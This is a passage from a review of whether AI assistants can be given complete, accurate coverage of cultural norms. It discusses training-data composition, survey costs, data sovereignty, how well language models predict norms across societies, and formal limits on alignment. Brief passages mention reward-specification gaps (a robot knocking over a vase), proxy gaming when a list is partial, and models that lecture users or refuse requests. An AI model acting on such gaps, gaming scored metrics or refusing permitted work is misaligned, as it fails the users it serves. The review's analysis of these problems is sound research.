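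They built no system to test this, though the argument is persuasive for a product like the hospital's. It helps the maker of a general assistant much less, because that company can't list its audience or its tasks in advance. The daughter in Singapore is more likely to ask a general assistant than a hospital's.

### What reaches the model

Recording a norm doesn't put it into a model. Developers first pretrain a model on vast amounts of text, then train it on smaller datasets that teach it to follow instructions, give replies people prefer, and reason through problems. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark which of 5.6 million items from ten datasets had cultural content.

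| Stage | Dataset | Cultural share of all items | Cultural share of medical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | 30% |
| Following instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12% | 6% |
| Learning preferences | UltraFeedback | 18% | 5% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The main cause is subject matter. Mathematics, which rarely has cultural content, makes up 89% of the reasoning items and 42% of the instruction items. But the cultural share also drops even when the subject stays the same. Of the 431 medical items in the reasoning dataset, 0.7%, or about three, have any cultural content.

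Sahu and colleagues call this a funnel, but they compared public datasets from different makers rather than following one body of knowledge through the training of one model. They say they don't know how much of what a model learns in pretraining it later forgets. The share is also higher in the preference data than in the instruction data, so it doesn't fall at every step.

The drop after pretraining is probably smaller than it looks. Sahu and colleagues gave the labelling model whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural, such as a festival. They also took equal numbers of documents from each language other than English, so 65% isn't the share in the full collection. Most of the material in that 65% doesn't record norms. For example, a request to translate a sentence into Brazilian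 Portuguese counted as cultural.

The most multilingual dataset they examined has 114 languages, under 2% of the world's roughly 7,000. Adding languages brought in more places, but a few dominated. Among cultural items in Portuguese with an identifiable location, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. Adding languages also did not raise the share of cultural content, and how a dataset was made seemed to matter more. Volunteers around the world wrote the prompts for the Aya dataset, and 68% of those prompts have cultural content.

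Sahu and colleagues also tried two remedies on a small model. When they gave an already trained version extra training on the cultural items alone, its score on a test of social norms rose by only 0.2 points and its mathematics score fell by 5. They then trained the untuned version on the full dataset, with labels for each item's culture, place, subject, task and language. It scored 73.4% on the norms test, 8 points higher than without the labels, and its mathematics score did not fall. Because they added all the labels at once, it is unclear how much the cultural ones contributed. Still, a builder should probably keep the group, domain and date attached to every judgment through training, and not only in the spreadsheet.

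### The price of a first pass

Suppose somebody decided to collect the missing norms. A rough estimate needs four assumptions:

- There are 7,000 groups, one for each living language. Language is a poor marker of culture, but it gives the right order of magnitude for a first attempt.
- Each group has 100 subtopics, such as the care of a parent who can no longer live alone.
- Thirty members judge one question on each subtopic. That is somewhat more than the 23 informants whom cultural consensus theory requires when the average informant knows half the answers.
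- Each judgment costs $5, which buys 15 minutes at $20 an hour.

The total is:

7,000 × 100 × 30 = 21 million judgments

At $5 each, they cost $105 million, or $15,000 per group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Even if translators, travel and checking tripled the cost, a large AI company or a middling government could afford it, so money is not the obstacle at this level of detail.

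The questions have very little detail, though. One question about caring for parents can't distinguish a father who agrees to move from one who refuses, and the informants in the earlier example judged those two cases very differently. The total rises quickly as the questions become more useful.

| What the builder asks each group | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One question per subtopic | 21 million | $105 million |
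| The same, for six subgroups (three generations of men and of women) | 126 million | $630 million |
| Twenty cases per subtopic | 420 million | $2.1 billion |
| One question for every pair of subtopics | 1.04 billion | $5.2 billion |
| One question for every pair, for six subgroups | 6.2 billion | $31 billion |
| One question for every set of three subtopics | 34 billion | $170 billion |

Adding subgroups or extra cases multiplies the cost by a fixed number. Covering combinations of topics raises it much faster, because a hundred subtopics make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Some combinations matter. For example, whether a son who inherits the family flat must take in his mother may depend on whether his sister has married. Most combinations, such as table manners and inheritance, presumably don't matter, but a builder can't tell which ones do without asking about at least some of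 them.

The answers also go out of date. Repeating the basic survey every five years would cost $21 million a year, which is easy to afford. Repeating the version with pairs and subgroups would cost about $6 billion a year.

All these figures are based on measuring every answer. If norms in some domains predict norms in others, a builder could leave most of the cells empty. Nobody needs the whole table at once, either. The hospital, for example, could ask 30 people about 20 cases for $3,000.

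Even the basic survey would produce about ten times as many items as the Dolci Instruct training dataset, which has 2.15 million. A developer who used them all would be training mostly on norms, but using only a sample would again leave some groups out.

### Too few people to ask

The version with every pair of subtopics requires 148,500 judgments from each group. If no member answers more than 100 questions, about 25 hours of work, the builder needs 1,485 people. With six subgroups, the number rises to 8,910. Many languages have fewer than 1,000 speakers, so the groups that speak them have too few people to complete the survey, whatever the budget.

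Small groups also provide lower-quality data. In a village of 200, most informants are related and have discussed the same cases, so their answers are not independent. Splitting the village by age and sex may leave only five old women, two of them ill. A builder could ask each of them more questions, but the target would then depend more heavily on a few people's opinions. Their neighbours could also easily identify which old woman said that a daughter should refuse.

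War, censorship or a government's refusal to issue research permits can also close a region to interviewers for years. Even when interviewers get in, some members of the group can't speak freely. A wife, for example, may not be able to talk to them without her husband in the room.

Payment can distort the answers too. If $5 is more than a morning's wages, people who know little about a custom will volunteer to explain it, and those who would rather not take part may feel unable to turn the money down.

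### Communities that refuse

Some communities that could take part choose not to. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, including who collects it and how it is later used. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They respond to the open-data movement, which promotes making data easy to find and reuse. A dataset that anyone can download is useful to scientists, but the community that supplied it can no longer stop uses it dislikes.

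In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe of Arizona, one of the 186 peoples in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, believing it was for research on diabetes. Researchers then used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010 and returned the blood. A company would find it harder to return a judgment about parents after training a model on it.

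A community may also keep certain knowledge from some of its own members. In 1976 a court in Australia's Northern Territory halted sales there of a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford. Pitjantjatjara men had told him religious secrets in confidence decades earlier, and they objected that women, children and uninitiated men could now read them. An assistant that explained such secrets to anyone who asked would break the community's norm about who may know them, so covering more of this restricted knowledge would make the assistant's conduct worse.

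Refusing to share its norms puts a community at a disadvantage, because a model will still answer questions about it using whatever its training data contains. That may be an outsider's ethnography from 1930, written without the community's permission. Communities therefore have a reason to take part on their own terms, for example by keeping the data on their own servers and licensing it for one use at a time, but this doesn't justify a company collecting the norms without their consent.

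It is also unclear who may refuse on behalf of others. If the elders of a clan association in Singapore declined to discuss the care of parents, a daughter in the clan might still want to describe what she had given up because of the custom. CARE gives authority to the community, while ordinary research ethics gives each adult the right to speak for herself. A reasonable compromise would let her describe her own experience but bar the builder from publishing it as the clan's norm.

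When a community declines to share its norms, databases should at least record the refusal. Garfield and colleagues could not tell whether a norm was absent or nobody had asked about it, and a blank entry would be even harder to interpret if it could also mean that the community preferred not to say. If refusals had a separate label, an assistant could tell the user that the community has chosen not to share its customs on this subject, and suggest asking an elder.

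## Whether measured norms predict unmeasured ones

A worldwide survey of norms costs much less if researchers don't have to measure every answer. Extrapolation means predicting a group's norms in an unmeasured domain from its norms in measured ones. If Singaporeans' answers about religion, trust and authority predicted their views on nursing homes, the hospital could infer the norms it needs from an existing survey.

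### Maps and dimensions of values

The best-known summary of national values is the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) lists its ten survey items: happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality, abortion, personal autonomy, and whether people put freedom and participation above order and stable prices. Principal component analysis finds the two combinations of these items that capture most of the differences between countries, and these are the map's axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival, a concern with physical and economic security, to self-expression.

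In 2000, Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported that the two axes explained about 70% of the variation between 65 societies on the ten items, so two numbers per country hold most of the information in ten. The axes explained only about 39% of the variation between individuals. The 70% doesn't apply to survey questions in general, because the researchers had picked items that fit the axes well. None of the ten items is about caring for parents.

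Schwartz's ten values form a circle. People tend to pursue adjacent values together, while values on opposite sides conflict, so a group that puts tradition first should care less about self-direction. Simply Psychology's *Norms and Values In Sociology* reports that Schwartz and Anat Bardi found much the same ranking in dozens of nations, with benevolence and self-direction near the top and power at the bottom. A builder could use this ranking to guess the priorities of a group nobody has surveyed, but not how that group differs from other groups.

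Hofstede's framework now has six dimensions, the four that Taras and colleagues studied plus long-term orientation and indulgence (how freely people gratify their desires). More dimensions preserve more of the differences between countries, but they are useful for extrapolation only if some of them predict the others or predict particular norms.

### A common structure in everyday norms

Everyday norms provide a more direct test than values because they concern particular acts. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, conducted in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours (such as arguing, kissing and eating) were in ten situations (such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview). They also said whether someone who disapproved of the behaviour would object to it as vulgar, inconsiderate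 or senseless.

People across societies largely agreed on which objections applied to which behaviors. For example, they considered kissing in a job interview vulgar and laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate. When the researchers split the societies into two halves by moral outlook, the two halves' vulgarity scores for the 150 scenarios correlated at 0.96.

Societies differed more in how much weight they gave each objection. The researchers measured moral outlook with dilemmas, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where people put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, to 1.3 in Sweden, where they put more on care, fairness and liberty. Societies with scores closer to Sweden's were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. The researchers estimated that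 the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden corresponds to an average difference of about 0.9 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, develop this into the Moral Flavours Model. It derives a norm from how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what type of concern it is (the behaviour's "flavour"), and how sensitive the society is to each type (its "tastes"). The model predicts 88% of the variance in norms across the 150 scenarios and 90 societies, and 76% across 19 contentious behaviours, such as euthanasia, in 42 societies. Because the same tastes predict both sets, the researchers think a society's tastes could be used to predict its "entire normative landscape".

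This is the strongest case for extrapolation. A builder could measure Singaporeans' tastes once, find out which concerns a nursing-home placement raises, and calculate the norm. But two of the model's three ingredients describe the behaviour rather than the society, and behaviours differ far more than societies do. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that the similarities between societies are much greater than the differences. Much of the 88% probably comes from what the 90 societies have in common, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts the differences between Singapore's norms and Sweden's.

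Norms have also changed in similar ways in different places. Over the two decades before the survey, crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, and flirting became less acceptable in 18 of them. *Global directions of change in moral norms* finds a global pattern for moral issues too, though with less data from the Global South. A builder might therefore update an old survey by repeating it in only a few countries.

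### How well language models predict ratings

Language models offer another way to extrapolate, since they have learned from text about far more situations than any survey covers. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 scenarios, such as reading in church. A sample of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario, and the models predicted the average ratings.

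GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings and were closer to those averages than any single participant's ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 98% of participants. The comparison favoured the models because they were predicting the average, while participants were giving their own ratings. Someone who disapproved of a behaviour but knew that most Americans accepted it would have counted as inaccurate.

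The models also shared some mistakes. Americans rated reading in church 6.4, presumably because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and Claude and Gemini also guessed too low. Errors correlated positively between every pair of models, so averaging several models' answers would not remove them.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) extended the test to all 90 societies. They asked four models, five times each, to estimate each society's average rating of each of the 150 scenarios, and compared the estimates with the survey.

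| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Estimated differences between societies, as a share of the real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models predicted well which acts people in a society find more acceptable than others, but predicted poorly which societies find a given act more acceptable. They also understated the differences between societies. Allowing for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the figures in the second column, which compares societies, only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

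Accuracy across societies depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which gives models more to learn from. If the pattern extends beyond the 15 behaviours in the study, models may be worse at predicting how societies differ on nursing-home placement, which few people would call vulgar, than on kissing.

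The results are mixed outside Western countries. Errors were larger in less developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings ranged across scenarios. Western societies had no clear advantage on another measure, which was how much of a society's departures from the world average a model reproduced. On this measure, where 1 means the model reproduced the departures in full, GPT-5 averaged 0.38 for Asian societies and 0.25 for both Western and African ones.

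Asking in the local language raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12. But no model could predict how Algeria and Saudi Arabia differ when asked in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States.

The survey used convenience samples, in which students made up 70% of respondents on average. This probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full sample, and telling GPT-5 to predict students' ratings hardly improved its accuracy.

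Models were little better at predicting change. GPT-5 correctly estimated whether a norm had become looser or stricter over 20 years in 52% of scenarios, while guessing "looser" every time would have been correct in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct in 65%.

Predicting how people react to a broken norm is a separate task. According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), open-source models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%, while people preferred restraint. An assistant with this bias could make the daughter in Singapore more afraid of her neighbours than she needs to be.

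### Khan and colleagues' three tests

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that researchers make when they use surveys to measure a model's cultural alignment:

- **Stability:** the model's answers don't depend on trivial features of the test.
- **Extrapolability:** alignment with a culture on a few issues predicts alignment with it on others.
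- **Steerability:** a prompt can make the model answer as people in a given culture would.

They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from 2024 or early 2025.

One test of stability used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. The models got the same questions each time, with changes only to the order of the options or to whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the countries' answers was 0.114. These format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that, so a researcher could mistake the effect of reversing the options for a cultural difference.

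The models also judged 600 pairs of job application letters. Each pair contained two versions of the same letter, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite ends of one of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six dimensions. So did telling them to act as a career coach or job applicant instead of a hiring manager. This change is less trivial, since an applicant and a manager might want different things from a letter.

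In another experiment, GPT-4o favoured some of 11 countries over others when it had to choose which of two countries to save a life in. It picked "no preference" every time that option was available. Khan and colleagues did not measure how much such changes would affect people, whose answers also depend on wording and format. Their results therefore show that these tests are unreliable measures of a model's values, but not that models are less consistent than people.

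The test of extrapolation used Hofstede's six dimensions for 65 countries. One set of scores came from human surveys. The other came from the models, each of which answered a 24-question survey as a typical person from each of 13 countries. For each set, the researchers took three steps:

1. They had a clustering program group the countries using all six dimensions.
2. They repeated the grouping with every possible subset of the dimensions.
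3. They compared each result with the full grouping, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

With only a few dimensions, agreement was close to chance for both the human and the model data. It rose above 0.8 only when the subset included most of the dimensions. So someone who knows only how individualistic a country is can't reliably tell which countries it resembles overall. In the human data, including indulgence improved agreement, while including competitiveness reduced it.

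This finding is about people as well as models, so newer models won't make it obsolete. But it doesn't rule out all extrapolation. Hofstede's dimensions are supposed to describe different things, so it isn't surprising that a few of them can't reproduce the full grouping. Two questions on the same dimension might still predict each other well. The 0.8 agreement also doesn't show that five dimensions predict the sixth, because the full grouping also uses those five, and agreement was bound to rise as the subset grew. The model data are also flawed because each model answered for different countries, so the program may have grouped countries partly by which model answered.

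To test steerability, the researchers told the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even with that prompt, a country's answers were on average closer to another country's than to those of a model told to imitate its people.

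Part of that gap may come from the format. A country's score presumably averages many people's answers, whereas a model had to pick one of four options. Even the most common answer in a country can be far from its average. Eriksson and colleagues avoided this problem by asking newer models to estimate averages to two decimal places. They also tried a different question and a different scale, and each time the models still underestimated the differences between societies. Newer models may therefore give a more stable picture of everyday norms, but one that still leaves out much of the cultural variation.

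### Noise in a model's position on the map

Nguyen and Ahmad examined how precisely researchers can place a model on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They put the ten questions to twelve models, most of them small, and told each to answer as "a human being" or similar without naming a country. They repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation, then tried 30 wordings in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question, they calculated:

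noise-to-signal ratio = (σ<sub>seed</sub> + σ<sub>prompt</sub>) / σ<sub>culture</sub>

Here σ<sub>seed</sub> is the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeated runs, and σ<sub>prompt</sub> is their standard deviation across wordings. The "signal", σ<sub>culture</sub>, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no valid ratio because the model refused to answer. In 49 of the remaining 117 (42%), noise exceeded the signal. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11.

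The 42% needs careful reading because σ<sub>culture</sub>, despite its name, measures differences between models, not countries. If all twelve models gave nearly the same answer to a question, even a little noise would push the ratio above 1. Adding the two kinds of noise also gives a higher total than the usual method for independent sources, the square root of the sum of their squares. If each were 0.6 times the signal, the ratio would be 1.2 by addition but 0.85 by the usual method.

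The study gives good reason to distrust claims such as "this model has Dutch values" when they rest on one wording of ten questions. It provides little evidence about extrapolation to Singapore, because nobody asked the models what Singaporeans think.

### Why averages are predictable and particular norms often aren't

The successes and failures mostly come from measuring different things. Suppose the hospital asks three communities to rate four ways of caring for a father from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable), and a builder predicts the same rating for all three communities.

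| Action | Community A | Community B | Community C | Prediction for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a live-in helper | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Use a day centre | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Use a nursing home, and he agrees | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Use a nursing home, and he refuses | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The twelve ratings average 5.25. Their squared distances from that average add up to 100.25, while their squared distances from the predictions add up to only 14, so the predictions explain 86% of the variance. The builder made them without knowing anything about how the communities differ. But the communities disagree most about the case of a father who agrees to a nursing home, and there the prediction of 5 is too high for A and too low for B.

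Measuring each community's general permissiveness wouldn't help, because all three average 5.25. A and B differ on this one action for reasons that an overall score can't capture. Perhaps B has a good nursing home nearby, or A had a scandal at one.

Averaging over many questions also makes countries look more predictable. Suppose a country's answer to any question is the sum of a general tendency, such as traditionalism, and something specific to that question. If the general part has a variance of 1 across countries and the specific part a variance of 4, the correlation between two single questions is:

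1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20

If a researcher averages 20 questions into one index and 20 others into another, the specific parts largely cancel out, and the correlation between the two indexes is:

1 / (1 + 4/20) = 0.83

The same data could therefore support both a neat map of national values and the conclusion that one norm barely predicts another. The second point matters more to the hospital, because its questions concern particular acts and often a single family, for which the group's average is an even less reliable guide. Similarly, in the earlier Re3Culture findings, people's questionnaire answers did little to predict which value they would put first in a concrete case. The cooking-game agents applied their learned rewards in new kitchens, but no people played there, so the predictions were not checked against human behavior.

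The survey of 90 societies suggests that extrapolation could save little work. Even with a correlation of 0.33, the best in the table of models, a correctly scaled prediction would reduce the typical error in estimating how societies differ on a scenario by only about 6%, compared with assuming that every society matches the world average. Asking people, with a median of 54 ratings per scenario and society, reduced that error by more than half.

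Predictions might be more accurate between closely related cases in one group, and the hospital could test this cheaply. It could ask 30 members about 20 cases, hide five of the cases from the model, and see whether the model predicts those five better than the average of the other 15 does. But asking 30 members about five more cases would cost only $750 at the earlier rate of $5 per judgment, so the hospital has little reason to rely on predictions.

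A company with thousands of groups to cover has more reason to use the models' predictions, if only to decide where to send interviewers first. It should still interview some of the groups for which a model predicts ordinary answers, because the four models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Some of those groups would therefore have the norms that differ most from what the company expects.

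## Whether complete coverage is possible in principle

A company with unlimited money, willing informants and accurate predictions might still be unable to specify every norm. Complete coverage would mean that, for every group and every situation, some target contains an answer that the group's members would accept. There are four main reasons to doubt that this is achievable: new situations keep arising, agreement on so many matters may take too much effort, groups and norms keep changing, and people may not know which rules a shorter list could safely leave out.

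### Gaps in every specification

Economists use the term "complete contingent contract" for an agreement that settles what each party owes in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people can rarely write one. They can't foresee everything, working out terms for what they do foresee takes effort, and a court couldn't verify some of the facts that matter. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. The reward functions that engineers write for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons. A similar argument applies to lists of norms:

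1. Any specification contains a finite number of norms.
2. Whatever those norms are, a situation could arise in which they give no answer, or an answer that members would reject.
3. So no specification is complete.

A short specification can answer every question. "Do whatever the eldest son decides" would settle everything about the father who refuses to leave his flat. But members would reject that answer if the son had been stealing from his father, and if the rule made an exception for thieves, they would probably still reject some of its results. The second premise is a generalization from experience with laws and contracts, not a theorem, but counterexamples are hard to think of outside closed systems such as chess.

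Some gaps are in the norms themselves. If a company started selling robots that could lift and bathe a frail parent, Singaporeans would at first have no shared view on whether it was acceptable to leave the parent alone with one. A survey that found no consensus would be accurate, but a daughter deciding whether to do this would still have no shared norm to follow.

People manage with incomplete contracts because courts, customs and shared understanding fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. Her contract in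 effect includes an unwritten term about vases.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need similar support from outside their reward functions. They think a system would have to predict, as the mover does, what the community would condemn, because building in the community's particular norms would be "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract." For example, the right answer about the vase changes if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, and changes again if those patients believe that breaking this vase would anger the gods.

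According to this reply, every specification has gaps, but the gaps do not make it useless. How well the reply works depends on who fills the gaps and when. A court can settle a dispute about a vase, but no court will rule on whether the father's sisters may resent his daughter for arranging a trial stay in a nursing home. The sisters will decide that afterwards, and they may disagree with one another.

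Language models have made part of the problem easier since 2018. Engineers once found it hard to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model can already make this distinction. But people nearly everywhere would agree about the phone, and the survey of 90 societies described earlier suggests that models do much worse on questions where communities differ.

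A partial list can also make conduct worse in the areas it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research on why schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, which are easy to measure. Teachers rewarded for scores would spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, if the hospital trained its assistant intensively on 20 recorded cases, the assistant could become less tactful about matters that nobody scored. The hospital should therefore keep checking the assistant's replies to questions outside the list.

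### Nayebi's bounds on agreement

The second argument is about cost. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation in which N agents, both people and AI systems, try to agree on M tasks. For each task there are D possible states of the world and a function, f, that gives each state a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the real one. They exchange messages and revise their beliefs until, for every task and every pair of agents i and k:

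Pr(|E<sub>i</sub>[f] − E<sub>k</sub>[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

E<sub>i</sub>[f] is the score that agent i expects. The agents have agreed when their expected scores are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small.

Nayebi proves limits on how much communication this takes. In the table, ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are, and each limit holds up to a constant factor.

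| Result | Communication needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits | Any method of communicating |
| Stricter lower bound | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | Agents first build a shared starting belief in a particular way, and each message changes beliefs only gradually |
| Upper bound | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages | A procedure that Nayebi specifies |

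Under the general lower bound, doubling the number of tasks doubles the minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The upper bound shows that agreement is always possible in this model, though reaching it may take a very large amount of resources.

Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, send messages that arrive intact, and know how each other's information divides up the possible states. Real people and systems lack these advantages, so Nayebi expects them to find agreement harder. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling, the resources needed to reach agreement can grow exponentially with D.

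The case against complete coverage then has three premises:

1. Aligning a system with all human values requires agreement on M objectives.
2. The cost of agreement grows at least in proportion to M.
3. M is too large for anyone to pay that cost.

Only the second premise comes from the proof. Growth in proportion to M is no worse than the growth of any list, so the conclusion depends on how many separate objectives there are. In Nayebi's extreme case, every distinguishable state needs its own objective. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a family, such as whether the father has fallen and whether he has a son abroad, produce more than a billion combinations. Complete coverage would be hopeless if each combination needed its own norm, but perhaps not if a few hundred principles settled nearly all of them.

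The lower bounds also describe a worst case. Nayebi proves that they hold for some tasks and starting beliefs, but doesn't show that they hold for the norms of real communities. Members of one community presumably start with much more in common than the agents in the proof.

The result probably doesn't apply in full to recording norms, because an interviewer doesn't have to make anyone agree. If 60 members favour home care, 30 a nursing home and 10 neither, she can record that split. With 30 informants per norm, her work grows with the number of norms but not with the square of the number of people. Even when agreement is required, N² falls to N if AI systems have to agree only with people, not with one another, according to *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of the work for a general audience.

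The model also leaves out a common kind of moral disagreement. All its agents use the same scoring function for a task, so they disagree only because they have different beliefs about the state of the world. A daughter and her aunt could agree on every fact about the father and still disagree about what the daughter owes him. To fit them into the model, a builder would have to treat the right answer as one more unknown fact, on which rational people would eventually converge.

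The dependence on M does carry over, though it follows from simple counting. M unrelated yes-or-no norms can combine in 2<sup>M</sup> ways, so any record that distinguishes all the combinations needs at least M bits. A billion bits fit easily on a phone, but asking people is expensive, as the cost estimate for a worldwide survey showed.

Nayebi's result about rare cases also applies here. An interviewer who collects cases at random will need about 10,000, on average, to find one that occurs in one family in 10,000. Nayebi concludes that overseers should concentrate on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous rather than cover all situations evenly. For the hospital, this would mean asking specifically about rare emergencies, such as a father with dementia who has started leaving the gas on.

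A commenter on Nayebi's summary raised perhaps the best objection to the argument that complete coverage takes too many bits. If a model can infer almost all of people's values from the text it learns from, the developer only has to point the model towards them, which takes few bits. Nayebi answered that the bound applies at whatever stage the model gets the bits, including pretraining. The commenter agreed but noted that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, since 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10<sup>15</sup> bits. In practice the commenter seems right about norms that people write down, but text doesn't help with norms that nobody has written about, and small communities probably have many of those.

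Nayebi recommends reducing the number of objectives, delegating some decisions, or revealing objectives gradually, instead of specifying everything at the start. The hospital could do all three by keeping a short list of firm rules, leaving some decisions to its social workers, and asking members about new kinds of cases as they arise.

### Groups that overlap and norms that change

A complete list would also need a settled set of groups, and norms that stay the same long enough to be recorded. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) doubt both in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They start from conduct in particular situations rather than from values, and propose that people usually act by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. A daughter at her father's bedside asks herself, mostly without noticing, what someone like her does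 in a situation like this. Her answer depends on whether she sees herself at that moment as, say, a daughter, a nurse or a Christian.

Sanctions keep these patterns in place. In this theory, a sanction is any sign of approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown, and a norm exists where a community regularly encourages or discourages some behaviour. Norms within a family also depend on the family's own history. Two brothers may have taken turns paying for their mother's treatment for so long that either would take a missed turn as an insult, though no neighbour would.

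The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of characteristics used to define them. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being religious or being the eldest child, divide people into 1,024 groups. Twenty-three divide them into more than eight million, which is more than the population of Singapore. No builder could interview 30 members of each group there, because most groups would have one member or none.

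Norms also change, sometimes suddenly. Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25% of the group. People probably give up a duty to their parents less easily than a convention. Governments can change norms too. American states legalized same-sex marriage at different times, which allowed researchers to show that legalization itself changed attitudes.

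AI systems may also start to change cultural norms. Language models already lecture users, refuse requests and pass judgment on other people's conduct. Leibo and colleagues expect these judgments to influence what people in a culture consider appropriate, if enough people read them.

One reply to the problem of defining groups is that a boundary only has to serve a stated use, so a builder can stop dividing groups once further divisions no longer change the answers. But a complete record would need a different set of boundaries for every question.

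Norms change, but an out-of-date description of them can still be useful, and its makers can revise it. An assistant's influence on those norms doesn't make an accurate description impossible either. Suppose that when an assistant announces what percentage of people accept nursing homes, the true figure becomes 30% plus half the announced figure. Announcing 40% would then be wrong, because the true figure would become 50%, but announcing 60% would be correct, because the true figure would also become 60%.

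Tipping points complicate this reply, because they could make more than one announcement self-fulfilling. Suppose acceptance settled at 10% whenever the assistant announced a figure below 25%, and at 90% whenever it announced a higher one. Then either 10% or 90% would be accurate once announced. By choosing which figure to announce, the builder would in effect choose the community's norm while appearing only to measure it.

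Leibo and colleagues would give up on a single finished record. In their patchwork view, which they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty, a society is like a quilt sewn from communities with lasting differences, held together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise rather than shared values. They therefore recommend giving AI systems more information about their surroundings, letting communities customize them, continuing to update them, and dividing authority over them among several bodies. No single company would then have to cover every group. But some groups would have no one to customize a system for them, and a family that belongs to several communities would still have to decide which community's assistant to ask.

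### Rules that nobody can rank

The obvious response to all these difficulties is to record only the norms that matter most. Leibo and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone could identify them:

1. To shorten a list safely, a builder has to know which rules are vital and which are arbitrary.
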